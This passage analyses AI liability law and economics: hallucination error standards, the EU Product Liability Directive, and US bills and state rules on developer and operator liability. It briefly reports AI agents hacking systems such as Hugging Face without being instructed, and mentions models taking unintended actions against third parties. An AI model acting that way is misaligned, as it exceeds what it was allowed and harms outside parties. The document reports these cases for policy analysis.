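On the travel assistant's cost curve, preventing one more error costs c/n, where n is the number of errors left per 1,000 answers and c is $1. A wrong date that does $30 of total damage therefore justifies a limit of one error in 30,000 answers. If a wrong answer about drug interactions does $10,000 of damage, the limit is one in 10 million. If inventing the meaning of an acronym does 25 cents of damage, the limit would be four errors per 1,000, which is more than the assistant makes without any mitigation, so no standard is needed.

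Lu favours a standard mainly because buyers don't fully notice hallucinations. If they take account of only a tenth of the $30 loss, they will pay for mitigation only until 0.33 errors per 1,000 remain, ten times too many. A standard corrects this even if some buyers are much more aware than others. Unlike strict liability and negligence, it also works when victims never sue.

Whether providers would stay in the market is less clear. Lu assumes that a seller adds a fixed markup to its costs, so a stricter limit raises the price but never drives the seller out of the market. The provider of a free chatbot can't raise its price, so it would have to absorb the cost or refuse questions in the strictly regulated fields. A workable standard would therefore also need to limit needless refusals.

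General-purpose chatbots also answer questions in many fields, and some questions belong to more than one. A question about flying after surgery concerns both travel and medicine, and the example's limits for those two fields differ by a factor of more than 300. The provider would have to identify the field before answering, and a regulator would have to agree.

The strictest limits on error rates are the hardest to check. To be 95% sure that a model makes fewer than one error in 30,000 answers, an auditor needs about 90,000 answers without a mistake. For a limit of one in 10 million, the auditor needs about 30 million. Accuracy standards are more realistic where a moderate error rate is acceptable or software can check the answers, as it can with train dates.

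### European law from December 9, 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and covers software, including AI systems. A claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These presumptions should considerably raise the chance that claimants are paid in AI cases, because the company holds most of the evidence.

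The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property unless it is used only for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination, and businesses can't claim. Someone with Winters's injuries could therefore bring a claim, but a traveler with a worthless $30 ticket and the Munich publisher could not. The directive doesn't change L for the most common harms from hallucination, and victims of those harms must rely on contract law or national rules.

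Even injured users may face a dispute over whether the directive covers a chatbot's answer. Under the directive's recitals, information is not a product. If a chatbot works as designed but gives dangerous advice, its provider could argue that the harm came from information and not from defective software. The claimant would answer that producing safe text is the software's whole function. For a health feature, the claimant's argument seems better, but courts haven't settled the question.

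The directive leaves the amount of compensation to national courts and sets no ceiling. A company can't use its terms of service to avoid liability, which removes one of the cheaper ways for providers to reduce L. It can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defense. Developers who supply free and open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, so the law doesn't impose damages on people who have no revenue to pay them. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for it.

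A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in other claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In October 2026 the European Parliament split over whether to revive such rules.

### American law and agents that hack

Congress has passed no general law on AI liability, so most claims depend on state tort law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration nevertheless wants to rely heavily on lawsuits to regulate AI. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that experts doubt whether American law covers agents that act on their own. If they are right, the liability cost the government is relying on may be close to zero. AI executives also signed safety commitments at the White House in September, which Trump called "morally binding",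 but commitments that nobody can enforce add nothing to L.

The gap is clearest for hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department cybersecurity official, who would not consider a charge under the present Act. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagrees in part, arguing that the first company this happened to could say it didn't know, but that after several incidents no company can. If so, each published incident would raise the expected cost of the next one and give companies a reason to keep incidents quiet.

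Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to hold both operators and developers liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that the agent was capable of hacking and they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, in Chinese). Hawley had spoken of reckless design, but this test for developers is closer to ordinary negligence. The knowledge requirement would be easy to meet, since every frontier developer now knows that its agents can hack, so most disputes would be about the safeguards.

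The bill would make payment more likely by removing the need to prove intent, and both federal and state prosecutors could bring cases. Victims could already claim compensation under the existing Act, which counts the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems as a loss. These are the main costs Hugging Face and the Australian government faced.

Murphy says executives could go to prison. Unlike damages, the threat of prison still deters when the harm exceeds what the company could pay. But a company can't insure against a prison sentence or cover it by raising prices. If executives can't tell which safeguards a court will find reasonable, they may withdraw useful agents to protect themselves.

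### Drafts on harm to third parties

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm that their agents cause. An earlier framework that Trahan drafted with the Republican Jay Obernolte would have preserved existing common-law remedies, including product liability (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026). Preserving those remedies does little for people who couldn't win under the existing rules, which may be why Trahan then proposed a bill that changes them.

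The SAFE AI Act goes further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed by early December. Hashim and colleagues report that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would cover the stranger's canceled reservation but not the user's wrong train date, so developers would be liable for the harms that competition does least to prevent. If claimants needn't prove carelessness, it would be strict liability for one kind of misalignment.

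The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, regardless of how much the developer could pay for any harm. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. These powers address disasters that no company could pay for, but they also give officials a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame an official who approves a harmful model, while few people will notice the lost benefits of a model that was never released.

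### Two opposite bills from 2025

Two Senate bills from 2025 divide the cost between developers and operators in opposite ways. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, which Democrat Dick Durbin introduced with Hawley, would create federal product liability for AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing a developer. Operators could be liable for misuse or unauthorized changes but could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

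The RISE Act would protect developers when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. According to the text on congress.wiki, the developer must publish documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses, and keep it current. The developer loses the protection if it was reckless or committed willful misconduct.

In De Chiara and colleagues' surgeon example, operator liability, which the RISE Act resembles, did better until the AI was fairly accurate. After that, developer liability, which the LEAD Act resembles, did better. The RISE Act's documentation requirement would improve the result if the surgeon could learn from it how accurate the AI was. But a developer could satisfy the bill by listing known failure modes, without telling a hospital how often its AI misses a rare disease, and a fully insured doctor would have little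 reason to ask.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### What states can do

In California, a company can no longer defend itself by saying that its AI acted autonomously, an argument similar to one Air Canada tried in its chatbot case. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill that made this change, the trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet opposed it as premature and likely to increase liability. The effect on L is probably small, because companies can still dispute causation and fault.

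Colorado's 2026 fault-allocation rule concerns how to divide responsibility among several parties that contributed to a harm. Such a rule needn't change the total award, but it changes each company's share and therefore its incentive to take care. The obstetric evidence suggests that people take more care when they pay mainly for their own mistakes. However, victims may lose part of their compensation if each company owes only its own share and one of them is a bankrupt startup.

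Federal law could override some of these rules. A Senate draft from September 2026 would have displaced state AI laws, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and created a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft from March, would also impose a duty of care and preempt state frameworks (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). The SAFE draft would leave stronger state laws in place. A single national standard makes it cheaper for a provider to serve the whole country. But if that standard is wrong, it is wrong in every state, and economists cannot compare states with different rules as they did with malpractice caps.

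| Law or bill | Status | Chance that the developer pays | Continued service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9, 2026 | Higher for injuries, unchanged for purely financial losses | Exempts noncommercial open-source software |
| California's ban on the autonomy defense | Law | Slightly higher | Little effect |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced | Higher for hacking by agents | Risk of prison may discourage agents |
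| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Higher for harm to third parties | More exposure for agents than for chatbots |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Higher for harm to third parties | Government could block a model |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025 | Higher | Relief for operators, more pressure on developers |
| RISE Act | Introduced in 2025 | Much lower when professionals use the AI | Relief for developers, more pressure on professionals |

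As reported, none of these measures sets the amount a provider must pay for a harmful output. The EU directive and ordinary American tort law base damages on the victim's loss, so even a law that made claims much easier would normally leave L below the harm.

Most of the new rules also won't affect American developers soon. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if the next Congress passed it in its first weeks, they wouldn't begin until the middle of 2028.
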